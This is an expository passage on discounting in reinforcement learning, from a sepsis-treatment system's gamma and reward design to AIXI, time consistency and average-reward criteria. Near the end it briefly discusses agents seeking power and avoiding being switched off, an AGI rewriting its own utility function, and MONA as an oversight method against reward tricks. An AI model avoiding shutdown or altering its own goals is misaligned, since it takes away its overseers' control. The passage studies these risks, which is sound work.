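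A developer could try to offer risk classes by telling a model how cautious to be. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test that financial planners use. With neutral instructions, all six came out as average. One version of Alibaba's Qwen scored 22.7 with those instructions, 44.6 when told to be bold and 15.9 when told to be cautious. But a model trained for mathematics still came out as average when told to be cautious.

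Wang and colleagues also looked for utility functions that would predict the models' choices between pairs of lotteries. The best one predicted 94 per cent of choices for one model but only 60 per cent for another, when guessing would get about half right. A fitted utility curve therefore describes some models' handling of risk poorly. Instructions could shift a model's attitude to risk in the intended direction but couldn't set it precisely, and showing the model examples of the desired choices gave unstable results. Further training worked best. Instructions may also fail to undo earlier training, since the models that Ouyang and colleagues had made more cautious stayed that way even when told to take more risks.

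## The discount factor in a system for treating sepsis

Some medical systems use a discount factor, gamma, instead of a cut-off like the liver score's five-year limit. One of the best known is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere published in 2018. It learned from hospital records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure triggered by infection. The system is no longer current, but later researchers kept much of its design, including a gamma of 0.99.

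Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, they traditionally aim for a fixed blood pressure, giving fluids until these stop helping and then starting vasopressors, but they still debate the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

### How the AI Clinician learned doses

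Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built the system from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis until 48 hours after it. A clustering algorithm used 48 facts about the patient, such as blood results and heart rate, to assign each step to one of 750 states.

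In each state the agent chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions. The researchers counted how often each action had led from one state to another, and left out transitions seen fewer than five times. The only reward comes at the end of the record. It is +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The policy that maximised this reward used less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors did. In a second set of records, from 128 other hospitals, doctors gave vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, while the AI Clinician's policy would have given them 30 per cent of the time.

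### What a gamma of 0.99 implies

The 2018 paper explains its choice of 0.99 in one sentence, saying that this value makes late deaths nearly as important as early ones. A death 20 steps (80 hours) away counts as −100 × 0.99²⁰, or about −82, and survival at the same distance counts as about +82.

If a patient is certain to die, the agent therefore gains by postponing the death. Dying after 20 steps instead of five raises the score from −95 to −82. Some doctors and families would endorse this, because three more days may give relatives time to arrive or show that the prognosis was wrong. Others would object that the patient never wanted three more days on a ventilator. The reward accounts for neither consideration. The researchers also excluded patients whose doctors seemed to have withdrawn treatment, since those doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival. That was sensible, but it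 removed the cases in which people had weighed a few more days of life against what those days would be like.

The agent also values a cure less the longer it takes. In an invented example, a fast treatment saves 90 per cent of patients and settles the outcome after five steps, while a slow one saves 95 per cent and takes 20 steps. The fast treatment scores (90 − 10) × 0.951 = 76.1 and the slow one (95 − 5) × 0.818 = 73.6. The agent therefore picks the fast one, and five more patients in every hundred die so that the outcome comes 60 hours sooner, which patients would probably not agree to. The slow treatment would have to save about 96.5 per cent to match the fast one's score.

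Discounting also makes the zero point of the scale matter. If gamma is below 1, a constant added to every final reward shrinks with delay, so it can change which treatment scores highest. In the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, by contrast, adding a constant to every utility changes no decision. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) scores survival as 100 and death as 0. An agent with this reward gains nothing by postponing a death, because discounting leaves 0 unchanged. But speed counts for more on this scale: the fast treatment scores 85.6, and the slow one would score only 81.8 even if it saved everyone. At a gamma of 1, the two scales always rank treatments the same way.

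A patient who died on day 60 still gets the −100 at the end of a record that lasts at most 72 hours. The discount therefore depends on the length of the record, not on the time until death, so a death that comes later in the model may not mean the patient lived any longer. Late deaths matter nearly as much as early ones only because the record ends within three days. If the steps had continued for the full 90 days, a death on the last day would have been 540 steps away and counted as −0.44.

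### Why engineers lower gamma

Engineers often have reasons to set gamma even lower. Rawat observes that they typically take the objective as given and ask whether they can compute the best policy for it. In *UGAE*, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2023) call gamma one of the most important settings to tune, because small changes to it can greatly reduce an algorithm's performance.

The main benefit of a lower gamma is less noisy estimates. To judge a dose, the algorithm has to estimate everything that may follow from it, and each further step adds uncertainty. A lower gamma gives less weight to later steps, which makes the values steadier but biases them towards the near future. The calculation also converges faster. The AI Clinician's training records contained roughly 197,000 steps for 18,750 combinations of state and action, or about ten per combination on average and far fewer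 for rare ones. When data are scarce, a low gamma can act as a regulariser, which keeps the algorithm from fitting chance patterns in its data.

These are good reasons, but they concern training rather than patients. An engineer who lowered gamma to 0.9 to stabilise training would get an agent that prefers the fast treatment to one that saves every patient after 80 hours, as long as the fast one saves more than about 60 per cent. Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention the general criticism that discounting may favour policies that do worse when rewards are not discounted.

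Sun and Tang train with a gamma of 0.99 but compare the finished policies with a gamma of 1, so that the comparison counts a survival the same whenever it occurs. Anyone who lowers gamma for technical reasons should probably do this too. It can't fully undo the effect of discounting, because the researchers can only choose among the policies that the discounted training produced.

### Changing the step and the reward

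In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) tested how much the advice depends on such settings. They varied the inputs, network design, step length, reward and random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). According to Sun and Tang, Lu and colleagues found that one-hour steps significantly altered the learned policy.

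Sun and Tang then compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. The policies they trained with one-hour and two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall, but the differences were small. On test records cut into four-hour steps, estimated survival under one set of policies ranged from 94.4 to 94.9 per cent, against 94.1 per cent under the doctors. Each estimate was uncertain by about two percentage points, so the records gave little basis for ranking the policies. The doses the policies recommended differed substantially from those the doctors gave.

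The agents in the comparison may also have differed in how heavily they discounted later outcomes, not only in how often they could change a dose. Sun and Tang give a single training gamma of 0.99. If this applied to each step at every step length, an outcome 80 hours away kept 45 per cent of its weight with one-hour steps, 67 per cent with two-hour steps, 82 per cent with four-hour steps and 90 per cent with eight-hour steps. The one-hour agent would have needed a gamma of about 0.9975 to match the four-hour agent's discounting.

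Changing the reward can matter as much. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a 2017 system whose reward included changes in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, and in lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The learned policy recommended lower doses of both fluids and vasopressors for severely ill patients, whereas the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. The two systems differed in more than their rewards, so the contrast can't be attributed to the reward alone. Another likely cause is that doctors give the largest doses to the patients closest to death, which can make the drugs look harmful. But *medR* (2026), a paper on reward design, cites evidence that small changes in a reward's weights can greatly change a policy.

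### Judging a policy from old records

The AI Clinician's designers could not test its policy on patients, so they estimated the policy's value from the records of patients whom doctors had treated. They used importance sampling, which gives more weight to a patient's record the more closely the doctors' doses match the policy's. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors.

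Few records match a policy for long. Suppose doctors gave the recommended dose half the time, independently at each step. Over 14 steps, close to the average length of a record, about one record in 16,000 would match throughout, or five of the 79,073 admissions in the test. Partial matches also count, but much less. Sun and Tang found that their estimates for the policy they trained and tested with one-hour steps effectively relied on about 48 of some 2,750 patients.

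Russell Jeter and colleagues criticised the evaluation in 2019, finding that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that, with this method, a no-drug policy can only be evaluated on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They added that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This answers the specific criticism, but the general worry remains, because the estimate for any policy depends on the patients whom doctors happened to treat that way, and doctors don't choose treatments at random.

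The 2018 paper also reported that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the AI Clinician's. Reading this as an effect of the doses assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If a doctor raises a dose because the patient looks grey and confused, and nobody records those signs, the data will link the higher dose to a higher risk of death without showing why.

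Even a perfect evaluation would not determine which gamma to use. It would measure how many patients survive under each policy and how long they take to recover, but choosing gamma also requires a judgement about how many hours of recovery time should count as much as one death.

*'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* (2018) reported that the team planned to trial the system in UK hospitals. A year later the designers described it as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. Later studies of how doctors use such advice include *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which built a tool on the AI Clinician, and Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues' *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026).

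A 2025 review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, does cite prospective evidence for TREWS, a different kind of system that warns doctors that a patient may have sepsis but doesn't choose doses. In a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. Doctors who respond quickly may also differ in other ways from those who don't, so the alerts may not account for the whole gap in mortality.

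### Rewards for pain, blood results and following guidelines

Jeter and colleagues had also argued for a reward based on short-term goals such as blood pressure. These rewards arrive within hours, so an algorithm learns from them more easily and gamma matters less. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can reduce long-term survival. They chose survival at 90 days because it is what matters to patients. This is a strong argument against using blood pressure alone. But patients also care about pain and about their condition if they survive, and researchers have recently tried to include more than one goal.

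*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) trains a language model to treat sepsis. The reward adds 15 points if the patient survives and subtracts 15 if the patient dies. It also subtracts 10 for breaking a treatment guideline, 0.125 for each one-point rise in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure on a scale that ends at 24, and about 1.5 for a rise of one unit in lactate. Taken literally, this lactate rise is as bad as a 12-point rise in SOFA, and breaking a guideline is as bad as a one-in-three chance of dying instead of surviving. The weights for SOFA and lactate follow an earlier system for sepsis. To keep training stable, the researchers divide the total reward by ten and limit it to between −2 and 2. A death without a guideline violation scores about −1.5, so when the patient dies, this limit reduces the penalty for a violation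 from 1 to about 0.5.

In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used data from 47,144 stays to train one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Both policies were associated with lower pain. Mortality was higher when doctors' doses were closer to the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.12) and lower when they were closer to the joint policy (−0.32). The two policies differed mainly in how they treated patients with many other illnesses. These are correlations in old records and have the weaknesses described earlier, but they show a doctor what a goal leaves out better than a single combined score would.

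The joint policy still depends on how heavily death is weighted against pain. The penalty for death is ten times the penalty for the worst possible pain throughout a stay, so without discounting the agent would accept an increase of up to 10 percentage points in the risk of death to eliminate that pain. A gamma of 0.99 per hour shrinks the death penalty at the end of a five-day stay more than the pain penalties along the way, so at the start of the stay the agent would accept an increase of about 19 points. Romero-Hernández and Camara chose the ratio of ten together with the technical settings, according to how well the networks predicted and learned. Those criteria are reasonable for choosing a learning rate, but they don't show how much pain justifies a risk of death.

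A reward formula can also include a goal that has almost no effect on what the system learns. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) describes a ventilator system that is rewarded for keeping patients within safe ranges. When the researchers added 100 to the reward for survival and subtracted 100 for death, the values the system learned had almost no correlation with staying in the safe ranges (0.04). When they replaced the survival reward with one for days off the ventilator, the correlation rose to 0.37.

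*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) learns the reward from clinical notes instead of setting weights by hand, because measurements alone often miss things such as how a patient responded to treatment. But notes contain only what staff thought worth writing down, so they include a patient's own wishes only if someone recorded them. In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue that researchers should publish and benchmark reward designs as contributions in their own right. This would at least let doctors see how a design trades one outcome against another, and object if they disagree.

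### Showing clinicians where the advice changes

Doctors who disagree about a reward may still agree about a dose. A sensitivity analysis finds out when, by solving the same problem for a range of settings and comparing the results. For the invented pair of treatments, the choice depends on gamma and on the score for a death:

| Gamma per four-hour step | Survival 100, death −100 | Survival 100, death 0 |
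|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Fast | Fast |
| 0.99 | Fast | Fast |
| 0.995 | Slow | Fast |
| 1 | Slow | Slow |

The advice changes at a gamma of about 0.992 in the first column and 0.996 in the second. Few doctors could say whether their preferred gamma is above or below 0.992, but they could easily choose between 90 per cent survival after 20 hours and 95 per cent after 80. A useful display would show them those figures next to the two doses.

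The same analysis is feasible for a model like the AI Clinician, which has only 750 states and 25 actions, so a computer can solve it again for every value of gamma of interest. Nobody has to choose a gamma for states where the recommended dose stays the same throughout the range. Where the dose changes, the doctor sees both doses and why they differ.

Such a display needs a baseline, because advice can also change by chance. Lu and colleagues were right to include random seeds in their analysis. If retraining the same system with another seed changes the recommended dose, a change at another gamma may also be noise, and more data would help more than a discussion of values.

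Someone also has to choose the range of gamma values. If it includes 0.9, the doses will seem to depend on a value judgement that no doctor would defend. For a decision about survival in intensive care, a better starting point is a gamma of 1 with a separate penalty for each day of treatment. In the invented example, the slow treatment then scores higher unless a day in intensive care is as bad as a 2 per cent chance of death. Doctors and relatives can debate that figure, and a patient who is awake can give their own.

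## Discounting in general-purpose agents

The designers of a sepsis system can test a discount factor on a few cases that doctors understand. A general-purpose agent has no particular task, so nobody can list the delays it will face, and its designers need a reason that holds across tasks for choosing one discount function over another. Theorists have proposed several such reasons, which rule out some discount functions, but choosing a value for gamma still requires a further judgement about how much the future matters.

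### The horizon that AIXI leaves open

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. He designed it to act well in any environment that a computer program could generate. It treats every such program as a hypothesis about the world and drops the ones that its observations contradict. Each remaining program *q* gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so simpler hypotheses count for more. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter has the agent at step *k* pick the action that starts the plan with the highest value of

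Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ)

The sum runs over the remaining programs, each *r* is a reward the plan would earn if *q* were the true environment, and *m* is the last step whose reward counts.

No computer can carry out this calculation in full, so AIXI serves only as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments with these weights, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. Hutter gives the example of two worlds in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action A brings rewards for ever and action B brings none, and in the other it is the reverse. No agent can do well in both without knowing which world it is in.

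The definition tells AIXI how to learn about the world, but it doesn't say what *m* is. Hutter calls the choice of horizon "the only significant arbitrariness" in the model. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes the formula with both a lifetime and a discount factor, and leaves both as parameters. (Someone also has to supply the rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a general class of utility functions, but doesn't choose among them.)

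Hutter points out in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that people often don't know an agent's lifetime, the obvious value for *m*, in advance, because how long they are willing to run a system depends on how good its output is. An infinite *m* doesn't work either. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that can collect a single reward, worth (k − 1)/k if it acts at step *k*. Waiting always raises the reward, so with a lifetime of 100 steps the agent acts at step 100 and gets 0.99, but with an infinite lifetime it never acts and gets nothing.

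Geometric discounting with a fixed gamma keeps the total reward finite. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter object that this only moves the problem into the choice of gamma, which sets the agent's effective horizon. Any effective horizon is too short for some tasks. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses, for example, but not for chess.

Hutter instead lets the weights depend on the agent's age, with a reward at step *k* counting for 1/(k(k + 1)). At step 10, half of the remaining weight lies within the next 10 steps, and at step 1,000, half lies within the next 1,000. He compares this to people, who rarely plan further ahead than they have already lived. The agent no longer needs a fixed time scale, but someone has to choose how fast the horizon grows. For example, with weights of 1/k^1.5, an agent at step *k* has half of the remaining weight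 within the next 3*k* steps or so.

In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, also from 2000, Hutter was unsure whether the horizon would turn out to be a central or a marginal question, provided it was large enough. His example of a large horizon was 2^(2^16) steps, which has almost 20,000 digits. An agent with that horizon would give up a million years of rewards for a small permanent gain that took ten million years to make up for the loss. Many people would object to that trade, so a very large horizon is no more neutral than a short one.

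### A plan that reverses itself

An agent is time-consistent if it will still judge its current best plan to be best later, as long as it learns nothing new. Suppose an agent weights a reward *t* days away by 1/(1 + t), the simplest hyperbolic discount function, and has to choose between a reward of 10 on day 5 and a reward of 16 on day 8.

| Judged on | 10 on day 5 | 16 on day 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/6 = 1.67 | 16/9 = 1.78 |
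| Day 1 | 10/5 = 2 | 16/8 = 2 |
| Day 5 | 10/1 = 10 | 16/4 = 4 |

On day 0 the agent plans to wait for the 16. On day 1 it is indifferent, and on day 5 it takes the 10. Waiting the extra three days reduces the weight by a third when evaluated from day 0, but by three quarters when evaluated from day 5.

People's preferences can be time-inconsistent too. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites an experiment in which many people preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but preferred $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

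The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, among discount functions that depend only on the delay, only geometric discounting avoids such reversals. This is because a consistent agent must keep the relative weight of any two dates fixed as time passes. Tomorrow and the day after are one and two days away today, but tomorrow they will be zero and one day away. The weight must therefore fall by the same proportion between delays of one and two days as between delays of zero and one, and the same argument applies to every later day. A weight that falls by the same proportion each day is gamma raised to the power of the delay.

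Lattimore and Hutter extended this result to discount functions that also change with the agent's age. An agent is consistent exactly when the relative weights it gives to future dates never change as it ages. Almost any set of starting weights is allowed, though *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) requires them to have a finite sum. Hutter's age-based weights are consistent, and so is a rule that counts everything up to a fixed date and nothing afterwards. A window that always extends the same distance ahead, like the liver score's five years, is inconsistent.

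Time inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter imagine an agent that values only rewards at the current step and the next one. It can collect a reward once, and the amount available grows with each step, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. Because the next amount is always larger, the agent always plans to collect at the next step and never does. An agent with a gamma of 0.9 collects the 3/4 at the third step. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports similar procrastination in a simulated agent with hyperbolic discounting.

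Such failures are probably rare in practice. Lattimore and Hutter note that many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead without serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards like these. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as those caused by rounding errors, do little harm.

Hyperbolic weights don't always lead to reversals. When they come from uncertainty about the risk of being stopped, 1/(1 + t) is the agent's chance of surviving for *t* days. If it is still running on day 5, it has evidence that the risk is low. Its chance of lasting three more days is then 1/9 divided by 1/6, or two thirds, so the reward of 16 is worth 10.7 and the agent waits as planned. It would take the reward of 10 only if it reset *t* to zero every day and ignored the evidence from its survival.

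An agent that knows it will change its mind can take this into account when it plans. Lattimore and Hutter treat its future selves as separate players in a game, each of whom chooses one action. For the agent that looks two steps ahead, this game has two stable solutions, one in which it collects at odd steps and one in which it collects at even steps. The two have different payoffs, and Lattimore and Hutter count the difficulty of choosing between such solutions as another reason to use consistent discounting.

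*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers what an artificial general intelligence would do if it could rewrite its own utility function. It could replace the discount function 1/(1 + t), where *t* is the delay until a reward, with 1/(1 + t + m), where *m* is the time since the change. It would then measure every delay from the date of the change, which would keep its preferences consistent over time. It might also decide against the change, for example because restricting its future self's options was easier, or be unable to make it because its creators had blocked such changes. The paper adds that an AGI whose utility function emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, since most discount functions are. This doesn't follow, because training doesn't select discount functions at random.

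Consistency also doesn't determine the value of gamma. With geometric discounting, waiting three days for the 16 is better than taking the 10 if gamma cubed is more than 0.625, or gamma is above about 0.855. An agent with a gamma of 0.9 plans to wait and then does, while an agent with a gamma of 0.8 plans to take the 10 and then does. Both are consistent, and so is an agent with a gamma of 0.01, which ignores nearly everything after today. Designers also can't start with a low gamma and raise it as the agent improves, because that would make the agent inconsistent. Hutter says that gamma has to be fixed in advance, but asks how.

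### Deriving the discount factor from axioms

Pitis, whose cliff example no fixed gamma could reproduce, tried to derive discounting from conditions on rational preferences. The preferences are over prospects, a prospect being a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. They must satisfy seven axioms. The first four (asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity) are a version of the conditions in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, and give a utility function in the same way. Independence says that mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better. The other three axioms concern plans that unfold over time:

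- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies that lead to the same course of events from a state are equally good there.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks its plans for later the same way just before and just after it commits to its next action.
- Horizon continuity: as an agent follows a policy for more and more steps before switching to another, the utility approaches that of following the first policy for ever.

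By dynamic consistency, the agent's utilities before and after an action rank all later plans identically, including gambles between plans, so they can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant. For each state and action there are therefore two numbers, R and Γ, such that

utility of an action followed by a plan = R + Γ × expected utility of the plan from the next state

For example, if R is −5 and Γ is 1.1, plans worth 100 and 40 after an action are worth 105 and 39 before it, and their order stays the same. R acts as the reward and Γ as the discount factor. The axioms don't fix Γ at a single value, so Pitis's discount factor can vary and sometimes exceed 1, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

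Several of the axioms are open to dispute. Pitis doesn't argue for the first four, apart from asymmetry, and notes that decision theorists have debated them for years. Most people's choices between Allais's bets violate independence. Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that an agent must refuse even the tiniest chance of it. Horizon continuity makes events far enough in the future count for almost nothing, so anyone who thinks suffering in a million years matters as much as suffering today should reject it. Dynamic consistency rules out the preference reversals many people show, although Miller and Yampolskiy point out that such people can still be rational by economists' usual definition.

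Pitis also assumes that preferences don't depend on the date or on what happened earlier. But people who keep promises or take turns do care about what happened earlier. He handles these cases by including the relevant history in the description of the state, which works in principle but can produce infinitely many states.

Following the axioms would also give designers more numbers to choose. A system the size of the AI Clinician could need 18,750 discount factors, one for each combination of state and action. Asking people for these numbers would be hard, because the axioms compare prospects that start in different states, but a real agent only chooses between prospects that start in its current state.

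Pitis also shows that gamma has no meaning apart from the rewards. If preferences satisfy the axioms and have a best policy, then for every fixed gamma below 1, some reward function makes that same policy the best one. Two designers could therefore use gammas of 0.5 and 0.99 and get the same ideal behaviour. But the formula for this reward function uses the utilities of the best policy, so the designer would already have to know them. The resulting agent may also rank imperfect policies in the wrong order, as in the cliff example. This matters because real agents rarely find the best policy.

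### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

Designers can avoid choosing the discount factor gamma by maximising the average reward per step over an endless run. No finite stretch of rewards affects this average, so a century of misery followed by endless contentment has the same average as contentment from the start. Reordering finitely many rewards also leaves the average unchanged, but an endless reordering can lower it by spacing the good rewards further and further apart. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) incorrectly states that any reordering leaves the average unchanged.

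A supplementary measure called bias partly fixes this problem. It adds up the differences between the rewards and their long-run average, so it counts the century of misery. But it only breaks ties between policies with equal averages, so any permanent improvement, however small, still outweighs the century of misery.

Hutter proved that if the average reward and the discounted value of the future both converge, they have the same limit for any discount function. The choice of discount function can still matter, because they may not both converge. Suppose rewards of 1 and 0 come in alternating runs, each one step longer than the one before. The average tends to one half, but with a fixed gamma the discounted value keeps moving between nearly 1 at the start of a long run of 1s and nearly 0 at the start of a long run of 0s. The limits also give little information about irreversible losses along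 the way, and Hutter mentions losing an arm as a reason to study more realistic environments.

A Blackwell-optimal policy is best at every gamma above the threshold where the best choice stops changing. It also maximises both the average reward and the bias, and the designer can specify it without choosing a gamma.

Denis illustrates this with a simple example. An agent can stay in place and receive a small reward at every step, or walk *H* steps without reward to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Staying is better only if the small reward is greater than gamma to the power *H*. If the small reward is 0.01, the agent will walk 100 steps when gamma is above about 0.955, but it will walk 10,000 steps only when gamma is above about 0.9995. The Blackwell-optimal policy is to walk in both cases.

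Denis finds it hard to object to walking, and calls any gamma below the threshold myopic. This seems reasonable in his example, where the distant reward is far larger. But suppose the agent already earns 0.99 per step and the walk takes 1,000 steps. The Blackwell-optimal agent still walks, although it needs 100,000 steps in total to break even, or about 274 years if a step is a day. Blackwell optimality ignores the size of any finite sacrifice, so choosing it means taking the most patient attitude possible.

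It is also hard to achieve. The threshold depends on the environment, so a designer who doesn't know how long the walk is can't tell whether gamma is high enough. Even at the right gamma, the values of walking and staying can be so close that a learning algorithm with a small permitted error returns the wrong policy. Denis shows that the result may not maximise average reward.

### Separating patience from caution

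A discount factor sets how much an agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones, but it also affects which risks the agent takes. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) presents a method that lets designers choose a discount function and an attitude to risk separately. The paper illustrates this with an agent that can head for one of six targets on a grid. The more distant targets take longer to reach, and most of them give one of two equally likely rewards.

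| Target | Step at which it pays | Possible rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 or 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 70 or 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 or 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 for certain |
| 5 | 9 | 70 or 20 |
| 6 | 11 | 40 or 30 |

They then calculated the best target for three attitudes to risk and two discount functions. All six combinations gave a different answer:

| Attitude to risk | Gamma of 0.8 | Weight of 1/(1 + t) |
|---|---|---|
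| Neutral | Target 2 | Target 1 |
| Moderately averse | Target 3 | Target 5 |
| Strongly averse | Target 4 | Target 6 |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both cautious agents choose a further one. Exponential discounting with a gamma of 0.8 reduces the weight by a fifth at every step of delay, while hyperbolic discounting reduces it by more than a fifth before step 3 and by less after it. The risk-neutral agent therefore takes the early gamble, while a cautious agent that has already ruled out the early gambles loses little by going on to a safer target. So a designer needs to know how an agent treats risk to predict what changing its discount function will do.

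Discounting can change an agent's attitude to risk over time. Moghimi and colleagues prove that, for smooth utility functions and bounded rewards, an agent that discounts from a fixed starting date becomes almost risk-neutral late in its run. This happens because discounting shrinks the later stakes, and any smooth utility curve is nearly a straight line over a small enough range. A curved utility function with ordinary discounting may therefore not be enough to keep an agent cautious about disasters for decades.

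Moghimi and colleagues also tested whether consistency improves performance on 50 Atari video games. Both versions of their agent used the same hyperbolic discount function, but one kept to the weights set at the start of a game and the other restarted them at every step. The consistent version did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. They ran each game with only three random seeds and trained for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, so the figures for individual games are rough. The comparison supports keeping to the initial weights, but it isn't evidence that hyperbolic discounting is better than geometric.

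### Inferring values from people who discount

Some systems learn a reward function by watching people, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The method requires an assumption about how people turn preferences into actions, including how they discount the future. If the assumption about discounting is wrong, the system treats impatience as evidence about what people value.

Suppose someone who discounts steeply takes a reward worth 10 to them today instead of one worth 16 in three days. A system that assumes a daily discount factor (gamma) of 0.99 calculates that the later reward is worth 15.5 today, so it concludes that the person values the reward they took at more than 15.5. If the system later chooses between the two rewards for this person with no delay involved, it may choose the one they value less.

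*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes behaviour that no fixed gamma would explain. A person who weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t) can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (30). Beforehand, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so the person goes home.

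When someone pays for a membership and doesn't use it, the simplest explanation for an observer who assumes consistent discounting is that the person enjoys buying memberships. An assistant that accepted this explanation would mistakenly buy them another membership.

Assuming the correct discount function doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that, when people don't discount geometrically, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best policy. In the gym example, for instance, someone who foresees that they would go home never buys a membership, whether the benefits of exercise are worth 30 or 10. They would welcome a friend who made them go if the benefits were worth 30, but would find the friend annoying if they were worth 10. A machine can't tell which is the case by watching them.

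Even an AI system that knew all of a person's rewards would have to decide whether to serve the person who buys a gym membership or the same person later at the gym, if the two want different things. Skalse and Abate note that "a better policy" no longer has a single meaning in such cases. Many people would side with the earlier self, although that self doesn't have to do the exercise and the later one may have discovered that it hurts more than expected.

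### Short horizons as a safety choice

Legg and Hutter considered limited farsightedness unacceptable in a definition of intelligence, but a designer who worries about what an agent might do with a long plan may want to limit how far ahead it plans. Lattimore and Hutter mention that explicit discounting has the advantage of letting whoever controls an agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

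One reason to keep an agent short-sighted is that a patient agent can benefit from keeping its options open. Suppose an agent can settle at once in one end state, or spend a step moving to a junction from which it can reach any of three others. If we draw the four rewards at random between 0 and 1, the best one lies beyond the junction in 75 per cent of draws, and a very patient agent goes there. With a lower gamma, the share falls to 75 per cent times gamma, which is 37.5 per cent at a gamma of 0.5. If the single end state is being switched off, a patient agent has a reason to avoid it under most of these reward functions.

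Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Agents that maximise average reward tend to move towards larger sets of possible end states. Money and computing power are also useful because they let an agent reach more outcomes.

The proofs assume that the agent finds the best policy in a finite environment it fully observes. "Most" here means most of the possible ways to assign rewards to outcomes, but designers choose rewards deliberately, and training may not produce an agent that maximises them. The results therefore give a reason to expect agents to seek options and resources, but they don't show how strong that tendency would be in a trained system.

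Setting gamma to zero would remove much of this pull, but the agent would then ignore the later effects of everything it does. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, proposes a way to keep some foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later, even if nobody understands why it does. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and on the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action looks for the future. If an action sets up a trick for later, the reward from the trick does not strengthen that action, so the agent has no incentive to prepare one unless the overseer approves.

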